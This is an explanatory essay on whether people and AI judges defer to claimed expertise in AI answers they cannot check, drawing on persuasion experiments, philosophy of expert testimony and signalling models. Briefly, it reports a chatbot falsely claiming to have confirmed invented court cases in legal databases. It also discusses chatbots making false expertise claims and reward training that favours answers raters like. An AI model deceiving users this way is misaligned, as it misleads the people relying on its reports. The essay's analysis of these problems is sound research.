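# Whether evaluators defer to claimed expertise when judging AI answers they cannot verify

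## What does it mean to defer to claimed expertise?

Deference to claimed expertise means giving an answer extra weight because its source is presented as an expert. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s as part of source credibility, mostly with speakers, newspapers and doctors as the sources. It matters for AI because people now ask chatbots medical, legal and financial questions, and developers use people's judgements of the answers to train later versions.

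Suppose a person with no medical training asks whether it is safe to combine ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet, and has to choose the better of two answers. One says that taking both for a few days will do no harm. The other begins "As a clinical pharmacologist" and advises against it. Both are fluent and mention the kidneys. If the person chooses the second answer because of its opening words, they have deferred to claimed expertise.

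### Credentials, claims, labels and style

An evaluator is whoever judges an answer, including an AI model that does the grading. An answer is unverifiable for a particular evaluator if they cannot check whether it is correct with the knowledge, time and tools they have. For example, a layperson may be unable to verify an answer about drug interactions that a hospital pharmacist could check in a minute. The same layperson might be able to check it with a free afternoon and a good database of drug interactions.

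A credential is a qualification, licence, title or post that an outside body grants and can confirm. Claimed expertise is much broader and includes any statement that a source is expert, whether or not the statement is true or anyone could check it. The statement is a self-claim if the AI system makes it in its own words, as in the drug answer, and a source label if a website or an experimenter prints it beside the answer. Expert style consists of features such as jargon, a confident tone, citations and tidy structure, which don't state that the source is expert but may lead a reader to infer it.

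Experimenters sometimes use very different kinds of source label in the same experiment. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, participants were randomly assigned to receive advice from one of three sources: a licensed registered nurse called "Nurse Dobson", an "AI nurse" trained on medical data to simulate a health professional, or plain ChatGPT. Only Nurse Dobson's label contains a credential. "AI nurse" is a claim about what a system can do, with a professional title but no licence.

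An older scheme helps to distinguish these. In *Credibility*, a review of research across several disciplines, Rieh and Danielson describe four grounds for believing a source, which B. J. Fogg and colleagues had proposed for computer systems. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions, such as that friends tell the truth and salespeople may not. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, which includes credentials. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, including of the source's type of language, which is roughly expert style. Experienced credibility comes from dealing with the source over time. The person with the ibuprofen question has no such experience, and if the source's own claim to expertise is the only evidence, they have no third-party report either.

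### Deference and bias

Suppose the evaluator would give the warning a 55% chance of being right without its opening words, "As a clinical pharmacologist", and a 75% chance with them. The 20-point difference is deference. Whether it is also bias depends on how much those words should raise the estimate. A chatbot can easily write them. If they appear on bad answers as often as on good ones, they should not raise the estimate at all, and all 20 points are bias. If only real pharmacologists used them, and were right nine times in ten on such questions, a 20-point rise would be too small.

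Some deference is hard to avoid. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*, a literature review, describes how people who cannot assess a scientific claim replace the question "What is true?" with "Whom do I believe?", which is often more feasible to answer. Most experiments measure only whether people make this substitution, not when it is justified.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

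In the standard account, which a group at Yale University developed in the 1950s, a credible source has both expertise and trustworthiness. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* defines expertise as a communicator's qualifications or ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness as the motivation to tell that truth rather than slant it for gain. A drug company may know more about its own tablet than anyone else and still have a reason to play down the side effects. The same paper mentions focus groups on medicines information in which some people regarded drug companies as the official source, while others preferred public agencies and universities because they thought them impartial.

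*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Work on trust in online experts similarly divides trustworthiness into integrity (following the rules of the profession) and benevolence (having other people's interests at heart).

The words "As a clinical pharmacologist" describe the source's expertise, not its honesty, and they are useful only if the source is telling the truth about being one. A self-claim therefore depends on the trust it is supposed to help establish. A credential partly avoids this problem because the evaluator can rely on the body that keeps the register instead of on the speaker. When a chatbot claims to be a clinical pharmacologist, the claim is literally false, though the advice that follows may be sound.

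### Who judges AI answers

Ordinary users judge AI answers whenever they decide whether to act on one. Companies pay raters to score replies or choose between them. Visitors to public leaderboards ask a question, compare two replies, and vote for the better one. Developers and researchers also give much of this work to language models, known as AI judges, because they are quick and cheap.

A rater's choice can affect answers the rater never sees. In a preference comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks one. A developer collects many of these comparisons and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers to questions. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters picked mostly score higher than the ones they passed over. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model without needing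 a person to read them, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common.

The data contain the raters' choices but usually not their reasons. If raters often preferred the second drug answer for its opening words, the data would look the same as if they had preferred it for being right. The reward model may then give higher scores for the opening words.

### The same text under different names

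Experimenters test whether a source label changes a judgement by giving the same text to different groups, changing only the label, and comparing the ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the label.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran an early experiment with history students at Yale. Each student read four short articles, one of them on whether antihistamine drugs should stay on sale without a prescription. Some copies of that article named a medical journal as the source and others a mass-circulation picture magazine. Five days earlier, about 95% of the students had rated the journal trustworthy, and about 6% the magazine. Over all four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with high-credibility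 sources and 6.6% with low-credibility ones. Students scored about the same on a factual quiz either way (84.0% against 81.5% correct), so the source's name seems to have affected whether they accepted an article's position but not how much they learned from it.

It is less clear that expertise caused the effect. For an article on atomic submarines, the two named sources were Robert Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and American students in 1951 had reasons to distrust *Pravda* that were unrelated to engineering knowledge. For an article on the future of cinemas, the low-credibility source, a film-gossip columnist, persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did, though the difference may be noise because each group had only about 30 readers.

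*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of 2,280 people read four short exchanges between a patient and an online service. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited and checked them, but participants were told that the author was a physician, an AI chatbot, or a physician working with AI. They rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic under the physician label than under either of the others, but no easier to understand. These results mostly fit the view that the label mattered only where readers could not check for themselves, since anyone can tell whether a paragraph makes sense to them. The empathy ratings are a partial exception, because a layperson can judge empathy too.

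Reis and colleagues found a label effect, which they call an anti-AI bias. Whether it is a bias in the sense above depends on how reliable physicians and chatbots are when they answer such questions, and a study that uses identical texts cannot measure that.

### Why real answers cannot isolate the label

Asking people to choose between real answers from experts and AI systems doesn't isolate the effect of claimed expertise, because the answers differ in length, content, tone and quality all at once. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a well-known comparison in which healthcare professionals preferred a chatbot's reply to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations, across 195 online questions, but the chatbot's replies were also much longer. Labeling the answers with their true sources would only add another difference.

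Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, show what goes wrong. They took 65 of the same questions and varied the real author and the stated author separately. Each of 1,454 participants read one reply and rated it from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for trust:

| Real author | Stated author: physician | Stated author: chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
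| Chatbot | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Across the four cells, the physician label adds 0.36 to the trust rating of either text, while the chatbot's text is ahead by 0.82 under either label. A study with honest labels would miss the label's effect, because it would have only the chatbot's text under its own name (3.58) and the physician's under theirs (3.12). Its results would suggest that the physician label does nothing for trust, or even harms it. Coders who did not know who wrote the replies found the chatbot's more structured and far less hurried, which may explain some of its lead.

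The exact size of the label effect is somewhat uncertain. Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who correctly recalled the stated author and passed other checks, and the remaining groups told "physician" were about twice as large as those told "chatbot" (978 people and 476). If the checks removed different sorts of people from each side, the remaining groups are not quite comparable.

Evaluators still think about who wrote an answer when it has no label. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it, and then guessed. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, but they gave higher ratings to the texts they believed an expert had written. They may have deferred to an imagined expert, or they may equally have liked a text and concluded that an expert must have written it. Distinguishing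 between these explanations requires randomly assigned labels.

Identical texts also remove the writing style by which people often recognise a source in practice, as Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) point out in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. They therefore varied style and label independently. They wrote financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same, and showed it to 285 US adults with a correct label, a wrong label or none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), a shorter paper by the same team, reports that planner-style advice was rated higher than AI-style advice on eight of ten measures even without a label. A wrong label raised ratings of AI-style advice on two of the ten, fit to the person's situation and overall quality, each by an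 effect size of 0.42.

### What an effect size of 0.42 means

Studies use different scales, so researchers compare results using the effect size, d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. A d of 0.42 means the averages are 0.42 standard deviations apart.

The effect size d can be converted into the chance that a random rating from the favoured group is higher than a random rating from the other group. If ratings in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the difference between the two ratings averages d standard deviations. The spread of that difference is √2 standard deviations, because the variances of the two ratings add up. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution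 below x. For d = 0.42, this is Φ(0.297), or about 62%, compared with 50% for a label with no effect. The physician label in the first study by Reis and colleagues raised reliability ratings by d = 0.28, which gives about 58%. These percentages are approximate because real ratings on a seven-point scale are not normally distributed and often tie.

An effect size also depends on the comparison. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 54 data sets on persuasion, and *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* gives their average effect right after the message as 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical model. The second figure matches the one for financial advice, but it measures the gap between a credible source and one that people had reason to doubt. The financial experiment compared labelled advice with unlabelled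 advice, and the wrong label was sometimes "online community" rather than "financial planner". With the planner label alone, the gap was 0.47 in an exploratory analysis.

The 62% comes from comparing ratings by different people, each of whom saw one version, so it doesn't mean that 62% of people would choose the labelled answer if they saw both side by side. Rankings give that kind of percentage directly. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants ranked four replies to the same request for advice, some from Reddit users and some from GPT models, with the sources hidden, and the researchers counted how often each source's reply ranked above another's. This is much closer to a preference comparison, in which the rater sees both answers and may notice that only one claims to come from a specialist.

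## When should a non-expert trust a claim of expertise?

Philosophers who ask when deference is justified have mostly considered human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that relativity is correct. He could check any one of the simpler beliefs, but not all of them in one lifetime. He might never be able to check relativity, since he struggled with freshman calculus.

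Hardwig argues that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He thinks this holds even if the layperson could never do the research, can't judge its merits and doesn't understand it. His main argument is that rejecting this view has an absurd consequence. In any complex society, more is known about most questions than one person can learn, so if relying on others were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. Scientists depend on each other too. Hardwig cites a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

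Hardwig concludes that a layperson who accepts that someone is the expert cannot rationally refuse to defer. The layperson may raise an objection, but the expert decides whether it is a good one. Hardwig allows exceptions when there are signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these signs matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

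Hardwig also holds that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert are evidence that the expert knows the subject, not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects this distinction. Almassi seems to be right in terms of probability, because someone who knew nothing about a question should change their estimate after hearing the view of a person who is usually right.

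Hardwig's argument shows that deference can be rational when a layperson has good reasons to think the source is an expert, but it gives little help in deciding whom to defer to. The person with the ibuprofen question has only the words "As a clinical pharmacologist" to go on. Hardwig admits that laypeople can expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions, and that checking an expert usually means asking other experts.

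### Arguments the evaluator can't follow

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and has no opinion of their own to help choose between them. A rater comparing two unverifiable answers is in much the same position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

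Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers a similar list of ways people usually decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that most of these methods fail with chatbots.

Goldman thinks arguments seldom help a novice directly, because the novice cannot tell whether many of the premises are true, but they may help indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other has no reply, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial courts.

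The indirect method looks weak for chatbots because they can nearly always produce a fluent reply, whether or not it is a good one. Magnus makes a related point about style. People who can write like physicists have usually learned some physics, so their style is some evidence of knowledge. Chatbots are trained on physicists' prose, so they can produce the style without the knowledge.

Magnus thinks the content of an answer can still expose obvious mistakes. When he asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it once attributed the idea to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had read the name of the thesis could see this was wrong. But sounding plausible is little reason to trust an answer, and both ibuprofen answers sound plausible.

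### Agreement between sources

A second opinion seems an obvious remedy. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when it adds anything. Let H be the claim, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that sources X and Y accept it. When both accept it, the novice should multiply the odds they gave H beforehand by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H) × P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

The fraction on the right measures what Y adds. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for X's true and false beliefs.

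Suppose a user thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the right answer to a question, and asks two chatbots that are each right 70% of the time. If the first says yes, the probability of yes rises to 70%. If the second also says yes, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds become 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%. If the second makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 70%.

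Magnus says that consulting several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than consulting one once. This is probably too strong for chatbots from different developers, which don't always make the same mistakes. But their training data overlap heavily, so the true figure should be below 84%, and the user can't easily find out how far below.

### Appraisals and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement between experts. A degree or licence means that established members of a field have judged that the holder knows the field's basic facts and methods. The ibuprofen user could look up a human pharmacologist on a register but would find no entry for a chatbot, even one labelled "AI nurse".

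A developer could instead cite an AI system's high mark in a licensing exam. That would be evidence of expertise, but perhaps weaker evidence than the same mark from a person. An exam tests a small part of what a pharmacologist needs to know, and examiners rely on experience of how well people who pass it handle the rest. They have much less experience of how well AI systems with passing marks do so.

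Magnus goes further and argues that a chatbot by its nature cannot be an authority. In his view, it has a model of how people talk but no model of the world, so it produces text regardless of whether it is true. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

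A system with no concern for truth may still give reliable answers. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a creationist teacher who does not believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately, so her pupils can learn from her. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. A system without beliefs would not qualify, but its answers could still be right often enough to act on.

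Magnus argues more convincingly that the user doesn't know how often the answers are right. Accuracy varies with the system, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. He tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find. A lawyer can follow a link to check that a case exists, but the ibuprofen user may not be able to tell whether a linked pharmacology paper supports the answer.

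Signs of interest or bias are often easier for a novice to spot, because doing so takes no knowledge of the subject. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot earns no fee, but its developer may gain from what it recommends. If the developer also trained it on preference comparisons, it may favour answers that raters like. Goldman notes that a bias is hardest for a novice to notice when a whole field shares it. If developers all rely on similar raters, their chatbots could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

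### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers, because a question that only experts can answer at one time may be easy for anyone to answer later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the repair worked. If someone repeatedly gets such things right when there were many possible wrong answers, luck is a poor explanation.

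Results also give novices a reason to trust credentials. Once they have identified some experts by results, they can reasonably suppose that the people those experts train and certify have similar knowledge.

Users test many chatbot answers in this way, for example by running a piece of code, but medical advice often goes untested. If taking ibuprofen with the blood-pressure tablet harmed one person in a hundred, 99 of every hundred users who took both would see no harm and might conclude that the reassuring answer was right. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that in some fields outsiders may never get a usable test.

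Even a good record may not carry over to the next question. Asking people about things you already know is a useful check on their expertise because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a decent account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a bad one of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name. A user who trusted its account of the thesis because it was right about inductive risk would have been misled. A developer may also change the system between questions.

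AI has one advantage over human experts, which is that its track record is easier to check. A juror has no time to investigate an expert witness's record, but a tester can ask one version of a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers and publish the results by topic. Experiments can test whether people adjust their trust when they see such a record or build up their own by using the chatbot.

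### What a credential is worth

Suppose that half of all sources are reliable and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are right 50% of the time. An evaluator who can't tell them apart should expect an answer to be right 70% of the time. Now suppose that 80% of the reliable sources and 20% of the unreliable ones hold a credential. For a thousand sources giving one answer each, the numbers are:

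| | Reliable sources | Unreliable sources | Right answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential | 400 | 100 | 410 of 500 | 82% |
| No credential | 100 | 400 | 290 of 500 | 58% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |

The credential justifies 12 percentage points of deference, but one holder in five is still unreliable. It is more useful when the evaluator has to choose between a holder and a non-holder. If the two give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the holder is right with probability (0.82 × 0.42) / (0.82 × 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.58), or about 77%.

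If every source could claim the credential freely and the evaluator could not check, all thousand would claim it. Their accuracy would again be 70%, so the 12 points of deference would be bias.

Between these extremes, the value of the claim depends on who makes it. If a share r of reliable sources and a share u of unreliable ones claim the credential, a claimant's answer is right with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × r/(r + u). Suppose all the real holders claim it, and so do half of the 400 unreliable sources that lack it. Then r is 0.8, u is 0.6, and the probability falls from 82% to about 73%. If unreliable sources were more likely to claim it, with r at 0.2 and u at 0.8, a claim should lower the evaluator's estimate to 58%.

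A false claim of expertise can still be evidence that an answer is accurate. For example, a developer could train a chatbot to write "As a clinical pharmacologist" only on questions where tests had shown it to be accurate. A user who sees a single answer can't tell whether the developer did this.

### Why a licence informs and a self-claim does not

In his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence explained how a signal can stay informative when everyone has a reason to send it. In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell which applicants are which. Education teaches neither kind of worker anything useful. An amount y of it costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2, because they find it easier.

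Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which leaves 0.5, so that worker does better by not studying and taking 1. It costs a more productive worker only 0.75, which leaves 1.25, so that worker does better by studying. Only the more productive workers study, so employers are right to pay them more. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2. If education cost nothing, everyone would get it, and employers could not use it to tell workers apart.

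Education is informative in Spence's model because it costs more productive workers less. If it cost both kinds of worker the same, either both would get it or neither would, and again employers would learn nothing. A pharmacology exam is informative because someone who understands pharmacology needs less time to prepare for it and is less likely to fail. Unlike education in Spence's model, the training probably also teaches the candidate something.

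The exam is useful to an evaluator only if they can confirm that the source passed. Otherwise anyone can claim to have passed. Suppose a false claimant gains g from being believed and loses L if caught, which happens with probability p. On average, the claimant benefits from lying whenever g is greater than p × L. A register that anyone can search raises p, and the threat of prosecution raises L. Neither is much of a burden on an honest pharmacologist. If nobody checks, p is zero and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

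A chatbot can write "As a clinical pharmacologist" as easily before a bad answer as before a good one, and it has no licence to lose. A developer could lose money or reputation over false claims and so would have a reason to prevent them, but only if users, testers or regulators noticed them.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what evaluators should do with their own opinion when they have good grounds to think a source is more reliable than they are. In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski adapted an account of political authority by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. She holds that an authority's belief gives the layperson a "preemptive" reason, which replaces their other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. She compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and may fear a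 fine, but neither affects the decision.

Zagzebski thinks a layperson is justified in believing an authority if they conscientiously judge either that doing so is more likely to get them to the truth than working it out themselves, or that the resulting belief is more likely to survive their own reflection. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) explains conscientiousness as using one's faculties as best one can to get the truth. She thinks surviving such reflection is ultimately the only test anyone has.

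Raz's main argument is that someone who merely gives the authority extra weight will still overrule it sometimes, and will then make mistakes at their own, higher rate. They can match the authority's accuracy only by always following it. Zagzebski adds an experiment with a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

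Lackey rejects this view and thinks an expert's word is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. One of her objections is that Zagzebski's test would make the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational, because people raised in such a group may conscientiously judge that its teachings will survive their reflection. Another is that even an authority's outrageous claims would replace everything a person knows to the contrary, as when a pastor whom the person accepts as a moral authority says that women are morally inferior to men.

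Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can defeat the belief that the source is an authority. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour should stop trusting the doctor. Lackey answers that members of many groups keep trusting leaders who say outrageous things. She also asks how the claim could seem outrageous if the patient's other knowledge no longer counts. Seeing that the prescription is absurd seems very much like weighing it against what one knows.

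Lackey also thinks Raz's argument fails on its own terms, because someone can always follow an authority without setting their own reasons aside. They can weigh those reasons every time and still find the authority's judgment stronger. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an evaluator is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the source is right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, so an evaluator who weighs correctly still follows it. When they agree, the answer is right about 93% of the time. The evaluator would reach the same answers here by replacing their own judgment with the source's, but weighing the two also tells them which answers are more likely to be right. An evaluator can do better still by following the authority except when they know it is wrong.

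These figures assume that the errors are independent. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann deny something close to this assumption to defend a limited form of replacement. In their view, an authority's belief normally gives a layperson reason to think that it results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. For example, if a user is worried about their kidneys and a pharmacologist has already taken the kidneys into account, a user who adds the worry to the pharmacologist's judgement counts it twice. *Preemptive Authority* extends the defence to outrageous claims. It argues that laypeople should not reject an expert judgement merely for being outrageous, since some outrageous claims are true, but that they can still reject some of them under the replacement view. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that laypeople should neither always add their own reasons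 to the authority's nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the source has already taken into account what the evaluator knows. A pharmacist who has examined the patient and read the records has probably done so. A chatbot has only the information the user typed, unless it can access other records. If the user didn't mention having only one kidney, that fact still matters in judging the answer, however good the chatbot is at pharmacology.

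Lackey's account has a difficulty with chatbots. She compares experts to advisers, whom a non-expert can judge partly by how clearly they explain, how well they listen and how they handle questions, even without being able to tell who is right. In her example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a colleague said so. Lackey thinks the oncologist should not simply assert the diagnosis, even though it is true, because she could not answer the patient's questions about it.

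Chatbots explain things well and will answer questions for as long as anyone asks. A human expert usually has to know the subject to do this, but Magnus's argument about style applies here too. The lawyer in his example questioned ChatGPT about the cases and received false reassurance. Asking for more detail helps mainly when the answer includes something the evaluator can check elsewhere, such as a case number to look up in court records.

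## How far do people defer to human experts they cannot check?

In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of persuasion experiments, Pornpitakpan concludes that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, but that high credibility can make a source less persuasive in some conditions. The effect of credibility depends on how soon people give their opinion, how much they care and whether they can follow the arguments.

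### The effect of the source fades

In the Yale experiment by Hovland and Weiss, trusted sources at first changed students' opinions more often than distrusted ones did. Compared with the students' opinions before reading, the net shift toward the source's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the 61 students in this analysis answered the same questions again without warning. The net shift was then 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones, so the trusted sources had lost their whole advantage.

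Psychologists call a delayed rise of this kind a sleeper effect. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it, because between 55% and 77% of the students in each group could still name the source. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students stopped associating the arguments with their source, so that a student who thought about atomic submarines no longer thought of *Pravda* at the same time. Their statistical test compared the change in agreement with trusted sources to the change for distrusted ones. It doesn't show that agreement with distrusted sources really rose, because a fall for the trusted ones could produce much of the same result.

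If the influence of claimed expertise also fades over time for AI answers, raters judge them when that influence is strongest, since they usually score an answer within minutes of reading it. A user who recalls the same advice a month later may give its source much less thought.

The source also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among those who didn't already agree with an article, 50.0% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, and 36.7% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Among those who already agreed, the figures were 71.7% and 51.2%. The articles were otherwise identical, so asking raters whether an answer is well supported, instead of whether they believe it, may not remove the influence of its source.

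Hovland and Weiss had no version of the articles without a source, so they could not tell whether the medical journal had raised belief or the picture magazine had lowered it. Only an increase due to the journal would be deference to expertise, and they thought it more likely that the magazine had lowered belief.

### People with little at stake

The usual explanation for these effects is two routes to persuasion. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, distinguish a central route, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on simple cues such as who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, draws much the same distinction and explains why people would use both. Working through arguments takes effort. A rule such as "experts are usually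 right" takes almost none but leads to more mistakes, so it makes sense to use it when a mistake would matter little.

Petty and colleagues tested this on 145 University of Missouri students. Each heard a recording arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half learned that the exam might start the next year, and half that it might start in ten years, when they would be gone. The recording was supposedly based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a local high school class. Its arguments were either strong, such as that test scores had stopped falling at universities with the exam, or weak, such as that a friend of the author had taken the exam and now had a prestigious job.

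The table shows the students' average attitudes on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Exam might start | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High school class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

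When the exam might affect the students, the Commission's name added about 0.1 on average and strong arguments added about 1.1. When it could not affect them, the name added about 0.7 and strong arguments about 0.3.

The students also rated how qualified the author was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Commission's name raised this rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. They seem to have judged expertise more by what they heard than by the label. They were able to do so because a student can tell that test scores are better evidence than a friend's career. The person with the ibuprofen question has no such way to compare two claims about kidneys. (The students were also judging a proposal, which is partly a matter of what they wanted, and not a pure question of fact.)

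Psychologists often cite Chaiken's experiments alongside this one, but they are weaker evidence about expertise because she varied how likeable the speaker was, by having a university administrator either praise or insult undergraduates. Her first experiment had 183 students in the analysis. Those with little at stake moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale towards the likeable speaker's position and 1.18 towards the unlikeable one's. Those who expected to discuss the topic later moved 2.48 and 1.88 points. Likeability made a bigger difference when little was at stake, as predicted, but the difference between the two gaps was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.25). The students' own ratings of the speaker's expertise correlated with opinion change about equally whether they had little at stake (r = 0.29) or more (r = 0.25), which doesn't fit the idea that people stop using expertise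 when they care about the topic.

In Chaiken's second experiment, 80 students in Toronto read either one argument from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one. Students with little at stake changed their opinions more in response to the likeable speaker (4.68 points against 2.18), while those with more at stake changed theirs slightly more in response to the five arguments (3.73 against 2.78). This time the reversal was statistically significant.

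The two-route pattern also appears outside the classroom. In *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, Verplanken (1991) gave adults of various ages and educational backgrounds a message about the risks of burning coal for electricity. More credible sources were more persuasive only among people who were less involved in the issue and less inclined to enjoy thinking.

Caring about the answer doesn't always remove the effect. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* reports an experiment that varied the importance of the task, the credibility of the source, and the strength and clarity of the arguments. When the task was unimportant, people's attitudes depended only on the source's credibility. When it was important and the arguments were clear, people went by the arguments. As the title suggests, a belief about the source may also bias even a careful reading. This should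 happen most easily when the arguments are ambiguous.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that there is one route to persuasion, not two. There is some reason to agree with them, because a licence, like a good argument, can raise the chance that an answer is right. A person who relies on a licence is then using evidence, and it may be the only evidence they can understand. The experiments don't settle which account is right, but both predict that people will rely more on the source when they can't or won't assess the arguments.

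Like the students who would have graduated before the exam began, a paid rater has little personal stake in the answer, because someone else will act on the ibuprofen advice. Raters may therefore defer more than users do, unless their employer checks their work closely enough to give them a reason to get it right.

### Jurors who care but can't follow the testimony

Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, but they can struggle to understand the evidence. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied what jurors do in that situation. Expert testimony that jurors struggle to understand is the closest human parallel to an AI answer that an evaluator can't check.

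In one study, 54 jury-eligible adults recruited around Princeton, New Jersey, watched a one-hour video of a trial adapted from real cases. A man claimed that he had developed cancer from exposure at work to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether the PCBs had caused his cancer. One expert testified for him and one for the company.

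Cooper and colleagues varied only the testimony and credentials of the man's expert, a biochemistry professor called Dr Fallon. In the simple version of his testimony, he said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the complex version, he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. His stronger credentials were degrees from prestigious universities, 45 articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. His weaker credentials, still those of a working scientist, were degrees from obscure institutions, a post at a large state university and far fewer articles. The company's expert always had strong credentials and gave complex testimony.

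After the video, each juror gave a verdict and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer, without discussing the case with anyone.

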